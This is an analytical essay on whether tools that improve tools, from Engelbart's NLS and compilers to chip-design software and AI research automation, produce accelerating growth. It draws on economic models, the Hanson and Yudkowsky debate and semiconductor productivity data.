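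Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's reply to Jones and Tonetti, objects to the fixed set of tasks in their model and argues that AI will be more general than the technologies of the past century. Jones and Tonetti anticipated part of this. In their model, a new invention is a new way to do an old task. Farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a tractor steered by satellite. They add that if every task is essential, inventing new tasks could easily reduce output. This answers the objection about new tasks better than the one about generality, because a machine that can learn almost any job may move from one task to the next much faster than tractors and spreadsheets did.

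According to the blogger Bayesian Investor, growth rises to 13% a year by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario, which assumes that something like Moore's law (the regular doubling of chip density) applies everywhere. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast machines will improve and take over tasks, because growth can be very fast despite weak links if machines strengthen them quickly enough.

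### Explosive growth without full automation

*Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth*, a post on an online forum, makes this argument with a different model. It adapts Tom Davidson's 2023 model, in which the share of tasks AI can do depends on the largest amount of effective computing used to train any AI system so far. Davidson assumed that AI would be able to do every task once that amount was large enough. The post instead caps the share permanently below 100%.

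The post gives several reasons to expect such a ceiling. Laws may reserve some jobs for people. State bar associations threatened the company DoNotPay with criminal charges over its plan to have AI feed instructions to a lawyer in court. Customers may also prefer people. Expensive buildings, for example, still employ doormen although automatic doors are common. Machines that could do such jobs add nothing to growth if nobody uses them.

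| Most tasks AI can ever do | Peak growth of world output | Years with growth of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85% a year | from 2037 on |
| 95% | 71% | 2037 to 2084 |
| 80% | 44% | 2038 to 2052 |
| 60% | 23% | 2038 to 2048 |
| 40% | 12% | 2044 to 2049 |
| 20% | 6% | none |

In the long run, the slowest tasks hold back every economy with a ceiling on automation below 100%, but growth can be fast before then. With a ceiling of 80%, growth is at least 10% a year for 14 years, enough to make world output almost four times as large.

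The post also considers an economy in which AI can eventually do every task, but some tasks need far more computing power than the rest. If half of all tasks need up to a billion times more, full automation comes 41 years after growth first reaches 10% a year, but growth still peaks at 37% a year. If only a tenth of tasks are this difficult, growth can peak before full automation, because AI is already doing most of the work.

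The arithmetic is sound. Each task that machines take over gives a one-time gain in level, and many such gains within a few years add up to very fast growth. But the assumption that AI takes over tasks within years comes from Davidson's model, and the post gives no independent evidence for it. At the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti inferred from the past, machines that started with nothing would need about 95 years to reach 80% of tasks, and the gains would be too spread out to look explosive. The post's results are also sensitive to details. Without any ceiling, growth peaks at 85% in one set of runs and 109% in another, probably because the author changed how automation begins.

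A reader commented below the post that AI for office work can spread as a software update and summarize a legal document a thousand times faster than a lawyer, whereas a robot that builds cars is limited in speed, costs a lot to copy and may take decades to reach every factory. The commenter mostly wanted to explain why cognitive work might change quickly, but the contrast also raises a practical problem for the simulations. If physical tasks are slow to automate, the share of tasks automated may rise quickly at first and then stall for a long time well below the ceiling.

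The post's main lesson for research is that progress can still accelerate as tools approach a limit on how much of the work they can do. A toolmaker who raises her assisted share from 80% to 95% in two years will progress dramatically faster, even if she always has to do the last 5% herself. But to meet the definition of takeoff used here, the loop would have to pay for its own computing power, and Davidson's model depends on training runs that keep growing by orders of magnitude.

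### Research fields that speed each other up

Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. The condition e × r > 1 leaves out these effects because it treats a technology as if it improved only itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress and automation in one field make research in the others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research, as in the economic loop described earlier. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

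The test has the same form as Burtsev's test for laboratories that learn from each other, but with technologies in the grid instead of laboratories. Growth accelerates if the grid's largest eigenvalue is above 1.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a little automation in a second field can matter. Suppose AI does all software research and 5% of chip research. A 1% improvement in either software or chips lets a company run 1% more AI researchers. In the Cobb-Douglas case, those extra researchers raise effort in software research by 1% and in chip research by 0.05%. Let r be 0.8 for software and 5 for chips.

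Software alone has an e × r of 0.8, so it would slow down. Chips contribute only 0.05 × 5 = 0.25. But because both fields draw on the same pool of AI researchers, the two figures add up to 1.05, and each field supplies the other with just enough extra research effort for both to accelerate. Even a small increase in chip research matters, because with an r of 5 it improves chips a lot. However, the true r for chips could well be 2, because the usual estimates don't separate researchers from their improving tools. The total would then be 0.9, and growth would slow.

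Davidson and colleagues calibrated a simple simulation to recent trends in AI. When AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the simulation reaches a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Like the toolmaker's equation with k = 1.5, the simulation must stop being accurate before that point, so the result is best read as a sign of very rapid acceleration.

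Besides the 5%, the simulation requires AI to do every task in software research, so it does not show that a small amount of automation is enough. A laboratory whose programmers and researchers still do a tenth of the work does not meet that condition. The result is better evidence of what could happen after one field is fully automated than evidence that tools that assist researchers could cause takeoff.

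Feedback through chips and revenue weakens one argument against augmentation setting off runaway growth. Someone who measures e × r for AI software and gets 0.8 can't conclude that the whole loop will slow down, because this wider feedback could make up the difference. The wider loops take longer, since a new chip factory takes years to build, while a laboratory can use a better program the same day.

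Davidson and colleagues also find that their result survives bottlenecks as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. This agrees with the toolmaker's case, where growth could accelerate only if the remaining work kept halving within r doublings. The disagreement with Jones and Tonetti is therefore smaller than the two conclusions suggest. In both models, weak links can slow growth and automation can speed it up. The models differ most in how quickly machines take over the remaining tasks, and both estimates of that pace rest on indirect evidence.

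### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues model a system with two algorithms, in which growth speeds up and then stalls because AI can improve only one of them. They call this a *growth spurt* and expect such spurts because AI will almost certainly help more with some parts of building an AI model than with others.

Suppose running a model takes 100 units of computing. Of these, 90 go to a program that AI can improve and 10 to one that it can't. Let the efficiency of the whole system determine how much research AI does, with an e of 1, and let r be 2 for the first program, with no crowding among researchers (λ = 1). If the system's efficiency is growing by 50% a year at the start, the spurt looks like this:

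| Computing used by the improving program | Total computing | Efficiency of the whole system | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 1 | 50% a year |
| 30 | 40 | 2.5 times | 60% |
| 10 | 20 | 5 times | 46% |
| 3 | 13 | 7.7 times | 18% |

The acceleration ends when the first program is three times as efficient, long before AI runs out of ways to improve it. Further improvements save too little of the total to sustain the acceleration. The whole system cannot become more than ten times as efficient unless somebody improves the second program.

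In the first few months, a temporary spurt would look the same as takeoff, because growth would rise in both cases without added staff or chips. To tell them apart, an observer would also have to know which parts of the system were improving and how much computing the other parts used.

A spurt can also end because the part that can be improved soon reaches its limit. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands and may still have far to go. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing a new kind of model.

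The same unevenness could limit what an acceleration does for the rest of the world. AI might get steadily better at improving algorithms, mathematics and code but only slowly better at messier work that depends on judgement or scarce data. Algorithmic research would then accelerate without a comparable acceleration in the economy. Cunningham and colleagues consider this narrow acceleration more likely in the near term. They add that it could still spread, because a narrow system searching for better benchmark scores might happen to find an algorithm that learns from very little data, which could help with everything else.

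One spurt may therefore lead to another by giving people the tools to automate the next component. If they automate it before growth has slowed much, a series of spurts can look like continuous acceleration. If each component takes longer to automate than the last, the pauses between spurts will get longer.

### Many tools and no single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argues in AI Prospects' *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that many specialized tools can automate research together, with people choosing the goals and connecting the tools. Much of the debate since Good has been about when a machine that designs its own successor will exist, but Drexler thinks waiting for such a machine is a mistake.

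One of his examples is automatic differentiation. To train a neural network, a computer must calculate how a small change in each of the network's internal settings would affect its errors. Researchers used to derive the formulas for this by hand for each type of model, which was slow and easy to get wrong. Software such as Theano automated the derivations and made neural networks accessible to many more people. Another example is the search for good training settings, where better methods often need a tenth as much computing as trying every combination on a grid. Both tools removed some of the work of designing an AI model, though neither could design one itself.

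Drexler says the same about coordination. Deciding which tool to use next, passing results along and checking them are tasks too, so other tools can learn to do them. A collection of narrow tools could then handle a wide range of research even though no single tool could. Language models already do some of this, because they can understand a request, write code and operate other programs.

This removes the objection that takeoff requires the self-improving agents of the older theory, which today's AI systems aren't. Acceleration depends on how much of the work tools do and how fast they do it, not on how many programs do it. But Drexler doesn't estimate how strong the feedback is. He also treats the automation of all research tasks as a matter of time. His examples, automatic differentiation and better searches for settings, can't establish that, because they replaced well-defined work that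 was easy to check.

He does say that removing one bottleneck brings only a small gain, while removing all of them would be a revolution, and Amdahl's law supports this. Suppose a research project consists of 100 equal tasks, done one after another, and each new tool makes one more task almost instant. The first 50 tools together roughly double the pace of research. The 99th tool also doubles it on its own, from about 50 times the original pace to about 100 times.

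## Engelbart's plan to build tools for building tools

In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, set out to build tools that would help his own team build more tools. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed that people should write, plan and reason at a screen connected to a computer, which hardly anyone had done. The researchers making these tools would be the first to get them.

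### A team that improves its own tools

Engelbart recommended starting with tools for computer programmers. Programs have an exact form that a computer can process, and checking whether one works is fairly easy. His researchers would also have to write many programs, so anything that helped programmers would help them build the next tool. He called this feedback "regenerative". In a later talk on the website of his Bootstrap Institute, he said it was the first thing he had called *bootstrapping*.

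Engelbart planned to start with four to six people. They would make tools for writing and rearranging text, use those to make more powerful ones, and work up to tools for programming as a whole. He wanted the early versions to be quick and rough, like scaffolding, because even these would help the team build the harder ones. Later, one group would keep improving the researchers' tools while another turned the results into systems for outside users.

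Engelbart wrote that the original group's research could probably "spiral upwards indefinitely". He did not claim that each round of improvement would come sooner than the last, so he was not forecasting takeoff.

He expected small changes to bring large gains, because people build complicated skills out of simple ones. Someone who can move a sentence instantly may reorganize an argument more often, and so plan a whole project differently. Nielsen (2015), in notes for a discussion of the paper, compares this to pencil and paper, which let an ordinary person multiply two nine-digit numbers. In a memoir that follows Charles Irby's *Doug Engelbart Introduction*, Engelbart recalls asking people to write with a brick taped to the pencil. He thought books and academic work would be very different if writing had always been that hard, and he asked what would happen if it became much easier. The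 brick shows only how much a worse tool hinders people, and as with SlowCorp's hurried researchers, it doesn't follow that a better tool would help as much.

To help readers picture the finished system, Engelbart's 1962 paper includes an invented scene set in the future, in which a user says that three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold gain is possible only if the tools assist at least 90% of the work. Nobody measured the real team's productivity.

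Engelbart had earlier favoured controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he wanted only enough formal testing to tell whether an innovation helped and which of two was better. He argued that if programmers became much faster, it would be obvious, and if no gains were obvious after a year or so, the group could become more scientific. This was a sensible way to build tools quickly, but it left no measurements from which to estimate the tool elasticity e.

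### What the group built

In 1963 Engelbart won funding from ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, and NASA and the Air Force also supported the work. His team carefully tested individual devices. It compared several for pointing at things on a screen, and counted the time users lost correcting mistakes. The first mouse, a small wooden device on wheels, consistently performed best. The team also tried controls that people worked with a knee or by nodding, but these gave them cramp.

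By 1968 the mouse was part of a working system called NLS, short for "online system". Its users could edit text on the screen, organize it into categories, link documents and combine text with diagrams. Programmers could use it to write and document NLS itself. Engelbart had a workstation in his office, and his colleagues shared another six to ten.

On 9 December 1968 Engelbart demonstrated NLS for 90 minutes at a computer conference in San Francisco. He worked on stage while a video link showed colleagues about 30 miles away, who could share his screen and take control of it. Irby, who was in the audience, got a job at SRI after going there the following week and refusing to leave the personnel department until he could speak to Engelbart's chief engineer, Bill English. Engelbart had expected everybody to start using such systems after the demonstration, but few did.

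The most direct evidence that NLS helped its builders comes from the next few years, when they had to rewrite it for a new computer. They used NLS on the old machine to write the new code and sent it over a network to the University of Utah for testing. In the memoir that Irby introduced, Engelbart recalls that the job took a remarkably short time and credits both NLS and the network. His account suggests that e was above zero, but he gives no figure or comparison with programmers who worked without NLS, so we can't tell from it how far above.

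### How the team came apart

By Engelbart's count, the team grew from about 18 people in 1969 to about 45 in 1976, or roughly 14% a year. If its output had risen steadily over those years, the added staff could have accounted for much of the increase.

In *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory*, Bardini and Friedewald (2002) use the team's internal memos to trace what went wrong. In 1970 and 1971, several of the team's most experienced members, including English, left for Xerox PARC, a new research centre nearby. The laboratory had also agreed to run an information service for users of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Engelbart hoped these users would adopt NLS and give the team a larger group to learn from, but many of them wanted little more than a library. NLS had electronic mail and an archive that collected more than 30,000 entries in five years, yet outsiders chose simpler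 mail programs.

Richard Watson, a senior member of the team, wrote in 1973 that the team had often seen users' needs in terms of what NLS could do, and so had sometimes failed to meet their real needs. He also found it hard to do research and run a reliable service on the same system. At a meeting in 1972, staff complained that the laboratory designed hurried, makeshift processes and never replaced them. Engelbart had recommended quick scaffolding ten years earlier, and the laboratory had evidently kept some of it.

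The laboratory also had personal conflicts, many about Engelbart's leadership. In 1972 he required the staff to attend weekly discussion groups, and he later offered to pay half the cost of a self-awareness course. Bardini and Friedewald think the course divided the laboratory further. For this part of the story they rely heavily on a former colleague's fictionalized account, so it is less certain than what they draw from the memos.

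SRI transferred the system to a commercial firm, Tymshare, in 1977. By then Engelbart's ideas were spreading through former members of his team. English, Irby and others worked at PARC on a personal computer that used many of these ideas, and Bob Belleville later managed Apple's Macintosh project.

### Hanson's UberTool

In his 2008 post about cycles of tools that improve each other, Robin Hanson also imagined a company called UberTool. It would keep its main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. They would then develop better tools, and the cycle would repeat rapidly until the company could "take over the world". Hanson asked his readers what it would take to convince them that such a plan was reasonable. One reader objected that people had never improved tools this way, because toolmakers had always needed both feedback and money from outsiders.

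The next day Hanson named Engelbart as the person he knew of who had come closest to carrying out such a plan. Engelbart understood years before most people how computers could help improve computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. However, he never proposed taking over the world, and he meant to share his results with it.

In a follow-up post, *Friendly Teams*, Hanson observed that the team did not come close to displacing anything, and that its tools did not seem to have made it "radically productive, even at the task of improving their tools". He added that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, but that date appears slightly too early. Engelbart wrote that ARPA and the Air Force gave significant support until 1977, although from 1974 more of it paid for work that other organizations wanted. His team therefore had about a decade of support for improving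 its own tools, which makes its failure to pull ahead more informative than Hanson's account suggests.

### Did the tools help people invent?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, replied to Hanson in "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", part of their collected debate. He argued that Engelbart's tools sped up the visible part of intellectual work, such as typing and moving text, but the brain still had to come up with the ideas. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with a typewriter, an improvement he expected to be 20% would turn out to be 2%.

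Yudkowsky thought a feedback loop depended less on how productive the users became than on whether they became better at making further improvements. He compared NLS to a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. A compiler that makes programs run faster can compile its own code and may become 50% faster. But the faster compiler is no better at finding improvements, so the gain comes only once.

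In other words, the assisted share of tool design was small. Suppose a programmer spends 20 of every 100 hours editing and the rest working out what to build and how. Her e starts at 0.2, so the return to research r would have to be above 5 for growth to accelerate, and e falls as editing gets faster.

Hanson doubted that the gains could be so small. He asked whether an office worker with modern computers was only 10% more productive than one with the tools of 1950, even at creating better computer tools. Nielsen's example of long multiplication is another reason for doubt, because pencil and paper greatly extend what a person can work out, even though they don't change the brain. Yudkowsky could answer that multiplication is a fixed procedure, but nobody can write down the steps for having a good idea.

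This explanation remains a conjecture, because none of the evidence is a measurement. Yudkowsky admitted that he was reading heavily between the lines of a single paper when he wrote that Engelbart had underestimated the hidden work of the brain. A low e would explain what happened, but so would a moderate e with a low r, or useful tools in a laboratory that was losing its best people. Engelbart had suggested a good test in 1962, which was to time how long a programmer took to produce a working program to a given specification. If the team had repeated this test with each version of NLS, they could have estimated e and seen whether it was falling.

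Yudkowsky also argued that software doesn't turn ordinary users into designers as good as Engelbart. His example was the shutdown menu in Windows Vista. The 43 people at Microsoft who helped design it argued for more than a year and produced something unimpressive. He blamed a shortage of exceptional designers, but the menu is at least as good an example of a low λ, where extra people add little because they get in each other's way.

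### A small team in a large industry

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have done much better even if he had travelled through time to see a demonstration of modern software. He argued that most tools need thousands of small insights, as well as a few important ones, to be effective. The small insights usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tools, rather than from a small team.

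In Jones's equation, a small staff slows progress but does not change k. Suppose a community of 45,000 people doubles the quality of its software in two years. If λ is 1, a team of 45 working alone would start at a thousandth of that pace and need about 2,000 years for its first doubling. If λ is 0.5, the first doubling would take about 63 years. Either way, the team would run out of funding long before anyone could tell whether its progress was accelerating. Hanson's explanation can therefore be right whatever the values of e and r were.

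Yudkowsky agreed that the outside world was too large to beat. If it has a thousand times as many people, he wrote, a team can't win with a 50% boost that leads to another 10% and then another 1%. Together, those gains come to about 67%, so 45 people would do the work of 75. He added that most of the progress a team relies on comes from outside. If the team makes only 1% of that progress itself, working 50% faster adds 0.5% to the total.

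The history supports this part of the argument well. Engelbart's team could improve its software, but it bought its computers from manufacturers. One of the first cost more than $100,000 in 1963 and had only 8,000 words of memory. After a crash, the researchers had to reload their program and their work from paper tape. They later designed their own display equipment, but maintaining it took one and a half people's time. Better text editing did almost nothing to make computers cheaper, and most people needed cheaper computers before they could use anything like NLS.

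The team's experience with the ARPANET service also gives some support to Hanson's point about users. For years the team had designed tools for expert programmers who were willing to learn a five-finger keyset. The service brought in outsiders with different needs, which the team was slow to discover. We can't tell how much faster NLS would have improved with a larger community, but the team clearly lacked information that only outside users could have given it.

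### Secrecy and the captured share

Secrecy would have weakened UberTool's feedback loop in one way. Suppose UberTool does 1% of the research in its field, and a 1% improvement in its tools makes its own staff 0.8% more effective. If it keeps the tools private, the whole field's effective research effort rises by only 0.008%. The field's e is then 0.008, so its progress accelerates only if r exceeds 125. If everyone in the field uses the tools, e is 0.8 and r has to exceed only 1.25.

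A secretive company thus gives up most of the possible feedback to keep more of the money. That might still be profitable if it could manage without everyone else's discoveries, but Engelbart depended on other people's computers, which suggests this would be hard.

The ideas of Engelbart's team, and many of its people, went to organizations that could use them, but very little of the benefit came back as money for the team's own research. Yudkowsky noted that individual scientists and groups find it hard to capture the value of their work, and that Engelbart did not seem to have tried to become another Bill Gates. Nobody has calculated what share of the value the team captured, but grants paid for its research, and Engelbart wrote that his own programme "virtually stopped" when the funders' priorities changed.

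If Engelbart's lab had captured more of the value it created, it could have kept the team together and paid for more programmers. The team might also have worked on different things, since paying customers would have complained sooner about features they didn't want. But lack of revenue better explains why the work ended than why it hadn't accelerated while grants were paying for it.

### Computing as everyone's UberTool

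Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought he and Hanson were looking for UberTool in the wrong place. One wrote that Engelbart had "pretty much" succeeded, though not alone, because computers, the internet and Google together had become a tool that extends human thought. Nobody could design the next processor, with its two billion transistors, without using the current one. Another reader argued that an intelligence explosion was already under way in society as a whole, with people and machines improving together.

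They were right that the loop reaches far beyond one laboratory. Engelbart's inventions were used mostly by people elsewhere, and could help many more programmers than the 45 or so at SRI. But a tool can be indispensable without producing strong feedback. The toolmaker needs a lathe to build a lathe, but a 1% better lathe may speed her up by only 0.2%. The computing industry also drew in huge numbers of new people and large amounts of money, so its rapid growth doesn't show that the loop was speeding itself up.

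Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was whether a machine in somebody's basement could race ahead of human society, and that society's own growth was the wrong comparison. That worry is reasonable, but it is separate from whether growth accelerates by itself. Growth could accelerate across a whole industry while its firms stayed level with one another, and one firm could race ahead just because investors gave it more money.

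One reader suggested that for people inside the process, the explosion would always seem about a dozen doublings away. This describes steady exponential growth well, because the curve looks the same from every point on it. In a takeoff, people could in principle notice the growth rate changing.

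## Chip design, programming and industry

Engelbart's team was small and bought its computers from other companies, so its failure to pull ahead is weak evidence about feedback loops that run through a whole industry. Chip design is such a loop, because engineers design processors with software that runs on processors designed with earlier versions of that software.

### Chips that help design chips

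Engineers use a specialized language to describe what a chip should do. Software translates the description into logic gates, tiny circuits that each perform one logical operation, then lays out the gates and the wires between them. Other programs simulate the chip to catch mistakes before a factory makes it. These steps take a lot of computing, so a faster processor helps engineers design the next one by letting them try more layouts and simulate more situations before their deadline.

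The most detailed figures on designers' productivity come from the industry's planning document, the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2011). It puts an average designer's output at 4,000 gates a year in 1990 and 1.2 million in 2011, a 300-fold increase, or 31.2% a year. At those rates, a million gates would have taken 250 designers a year to design in 1990 and about one designer a year in 2011. The roadmap divides the gain among nine changes.

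| Year | Change | Gain | Gates per designer per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | Design teams run automatic placement and wiring themselves | 1.4 times | 5,550 |
| 1995 | One engineer takes a block of the chip through every step | 1.6 | 9,090 |
| 1997 | Teams reuse small finished blocks | 4.4 | 40,000 |
| 1999 | Teams reuse large blocks | 1.4 | 56,000 |
| 2001 | One set of programs covers every step from description to layout | 1.6 | 91,000 |
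| 2003 | One set of programs covers checking | 1.4 | 125,000 |
| 2005 | Engineers model the chip in more abstract terms | 1.6 | 200,000 |
| 2007 | Teams reuse very large blocks | 3 | 600,000 |
| 2009 | Chips contain many identical cores | 2 | 1,200,000 |

Multiplying the rows of each type together gives a factor of about 37 for reusing blocks and repeating identical cores, 5 for software, and the remaining 1.6 for the reorganization of 1995. Reuse is also a feedback loop, because a finished design becomes part of the next one, but it would help even if computers never got faster. So only part of the 300-fold gain can have come from better chips running better design software.

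The figures are rough. ITRS took them from a consulting firm, and mentions a Japanese estimate for 1999 that was 6 times higher for new designs and 12 times higher for reused ones. It also calculates that the hardware of a typical chip for a portable device cost $25.7 million to design in 2011 and would have cost $7.7 billion without the innovations since 1993. The second number is 300 times the first, so it only restates the productivity estimate. Companies would have made simpler chips rather than pay $7.7 billion for that design.

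### Why the loop did not run away

Chip density grew roughly 1,450-fold between 1990 and 2011, a fast but steady doubling about every two years, while designers became 300 times as productive. Filling a chip of a given size therefore took almost five times as much of their time in 2011 as in 1990. According to Kahng, Lee and Li in *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology*, each new manufacturing process since about 2007 has allowed twice the density of the last, but leading products have become only 1.6 times as dense with each process.

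The loop stayed weak partly because chips get denser mainly through advances in manufacturing, where better design software is of limited help. A designer who can handle twice as many gates makes better use of the next manufacturing process but does little to make that process arrive sooner.

Software also needs more computing to lay out a denser chip. If the computing needed rises 2.8-fold when the number of gates doubles, a computer twice as fast still takes 1.4 times as long to finish. According to ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2007), computers can't practically find the best possible layout, so the programs rely on rules of thumb that toolmakers have to keep improving.

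Kahng and his colleagues measured some of that improvement by running versions of a leading layout program from 2010 to 2015 on the same small designs. Layouts from the 2010 version had 13% more wiring and used 9% more power than those from the 2015 version. The 2010 version also took 31% longer to run, although the 2012 version was even slower. Those are modest gains for five years. On a newer manufacturing process, the 2010 and 2012 versions could not produce a usable layout of one test design, which suggests that toolmakers spent much of their effort keeping up with changes in manufacturing.

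The largest obstacle was checking. Harry Foster writes in *Part 8* of Siemens' report on a 2022 survey of chip projects that the number of design engineers on an average project grew by 2.7% a year between 2007 and 2022, while the number of verification engineers, who look for mistakes, grew by 6.2% a year. Over those 15 years, the number of design engineers grew by half and the number of verification engineers grew to two and a half times its original size. The two groups were about equal in size by 2022, so the whole team had nearly doubled. Design engineers also spent 49% of their time on verification. If the verification engineers did nothing else, checking took about three quarters of the team's time. Software that did all the remaining design work instantly would have sped up the project by only about a third.

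Verification tools improved enough to keep pace with design. Siemens' *Part 8* for the 2018 survey reports that verification took 53% of project time, a share that had barely changed since 2012 even though chips had become much larger. But that share would have to fall before faster design tools could help much more than they do now. Siemens' *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that it was still about half and that most projects were late.

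Foster reports in Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of chip projects worked the first time a factory made them, down from 14.4% in 2024. He attributes the drop to the chips rather than the tools, because more chips now combine many processors with software and safety requirements, and mistakes arise from how these parts interact. Siemens sells verification software, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious, but the pattern fits the rest of the record. When tools made it cheaper to design a chip of a given complexity, companies chose to build more complex ones.

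In 1997 SEMATECH, a research consortium of chip makers, warned that manufacturing productivity was growing by about 40% a year but design productivity by only about 20%. At those rates, design teams would have had to grow tenfold over 15 years. Foster (2013), in *Why the design productivity gap never happened*, says the industry never felt the effects. The ITRS table suggests that reuse is a large part of the reason.

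Meanwhile, the loop kept receiving people and money from outside. Companies tracked in the industry's statistics employed 51,328 people in early 2022 (ESD Alliance, *Electronic System Design Industry Logs 12.1% Year-Over-Year Revenue Growth in Q1 2022*, 2022) and 72,544 four years later (SEMI, *Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.7 Billion in Revenue in Q1 2026*, 2026), an increase of about 9% a year. Chip research as a whole grew even more over the long run, 18-fold according to Bloom and colleagues. Steady growth with so many added people again suggests a feedback strength k below 1.

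Makers of design software also earned little compared with chipmakers. Kahng and his colleagues put design software revenue at just over 2% of chip revenue over two decades. In 2007 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors called the cost of design the greatest threat to continued progress in chips, yet the industry invested much more in manufacturing processes than in design tools.

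### How close chip design is to doing without people

The 2007 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) forecast software that automates the design of whole systems by 2019, and software that builds a chip from a specification by 2021. The 2011 edition moved those dates to 2023 and 2025, which left both goals as far away as they had been in 2007.

AI agents have now revived them. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of the field, found that no agent based on a language model had yet taken an industrial-grade chip to the factory without human help. A few months later, *Design Conductor* (2026) described an agent that, by its developers' account, independently designed a processor that can run Linux at 1.5 GHz. They say this is still far from the most advanced chips, which cost well over $400 million to bring to market and occupy hundreds of engineers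 for 18 to 36 months. They argue that an agent has to do the entire job to avoid the limit in Amdahl's law.

Agents may also adopt new tools more readily than people do. For years, engineers have been able to describe a chip more abstractly and let software fill in the details, but few did. *Can Agents Design Better Chips with a Higher Level Abstraction?* (2026) attributes this to habit and to the difficulty of reading and correcting the software's output. An agent has no such habits and can work through the output. The paper cites OpenAI's Jalapeño chip, announced in August 2026, as an example of combining agents with these tools. If slow adoption by people helped slow the loop, it may run faster with agents than its history suggests, though checking the results would still take time.

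### Compilers and Brooks's argument

Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand and kept track of where every number was stored in memory. From the 1950s, compilers took over this work, translating programs written in something close to ordinary algebra. Programmers soon wrote compilers in high-level languages too, so each compiler helped them build the next.

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, considered how much such tools could help in his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet". He divided programming into two parts. The essential part is working out what the program must do and designing it so that its pieces fit together. The incidental part (Brooks called it "accidental") is putting that design into a form a computer can run. He predicted that no single development in technology or management would make programmers ten times as productive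 within a decade.

By Amdahl's law, removing all the incidental work makes programmers ten times as fast only if that work took up at least nine tenths of their time. Brooks credited high-level languages with at least a fivefold gain, which is possible only if at least 80 of every 100 programming hours were once incidental. A fivefold gain leaves 20 of those 100 hours. If half of the remaining hours are incidental, removing them all only doubles programmers' speed again.

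Brooks returned to the subject in 1995 in the essay "'No Silver Bullet' Refired". He estimated that the incidental part was about half of the work or less, and noted that none of his critics had claimed it was as much as nine tenths. He called the estimate his opinion and said measurement could settle the question. His conclusion depends on that fraction, so it is only as reliable as an experienced manager's guess.

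Chip design allows a partial check of Brooks's prediction because people in the field tried to measure productivity. As he predicted, none of the nine changes in the ITRS table brought a tenfold gain. The largest gain was 4.4-fold, and ITRS forecast no later improvement larger than fourfold. But designers as a group became ten times as productive about every eight and a half years, because each gain multiplied the ones before it. Brooks's argument limits what one tool can do to a given mix of work, but not what a long series of tools can do, especially when people also stop redoing old work. Brooks recognized this, and thought that buying existing software instead of writing it was one of the most promising approaches.

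The line between the two parts can also move. A programmer in 1955 might have considered deciding how to use scarce memory an essential part of the design, but software now makes much of that decision. An AI tool that chooses an algorithm or proposes a structure for a whole program does some of what Brooks considered essential. In *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, Newman applies Brooks's nine-tenths figure to all the tasks in AI research, and a good enough AI could in principle do that share of them.

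It is hard to say whether compilers made software improve faster and faster, because nobody has a good long-run measure of software output. Yudkowsky's objection that a faster compiler is no better at finding improvements suggests that they didn't. Hardly anyone was a programmer in 1950, while *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) counts about 1.8 million software developers. Because so many more people were writing software, a large rise in the amount of it would not be a sign of runaway growth. Compilers are better evidence about the size of a tool's effect than about the growth that followed.

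### When growth did accelerate

The world economy is a major counterexample, because its growth has sped up over the long run. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses estimates in which world output first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, by more than 0.3% around 1400, and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. The growth rate took about 6,400 years to increase tenfold the first time and about 500 years the second time.

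In the explanation Davidson finds most useful, better ideas raise output, more output feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Ideas play a special role because everyone can use them at once. Twice as many farmers need twice as many ploughs, but they can all use the same better way to plough. If the numbers of people and ploughs double and methods also improve, output more than doubles. By the definition used here, this counts as takeoff because the loop itself produced the added people.

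The loop through people can be much stronger than any loop through tools that serve a fixed number of people. Suppose land accounts for a third of farm output. A 1% improvement in farming raises output per person by 1%, so families can raise more children. Each 1% of population growth on the same land lowers output per person by about a third of a percent, so the population can grow by about 3% before living standards fall back to where they started. If 3% more people do 3% more of the thinking, then e is 3. Even if the return to research, r, is only 0.5, e × r is 1.5 and growth accelerates. By comparison, the toolmaker's e started at 0.8 and could only fall under Amdahl's law.

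This loop broke in about 1880, when families in developed countries began to have fewer children as they became richer, so more output meant richer people instead of more people. Growth stopped accelerating soon afterwards. Output per person in the leading economies has risen by about 2% a year ever since, even though the number of researchers has grown exponentially. Davidson thinks it about 75% likely that population growth ultimately explains this steady rise. If so, economic growth should slow during this century as population growth slows, unless something like AI takes the place of the missing people.

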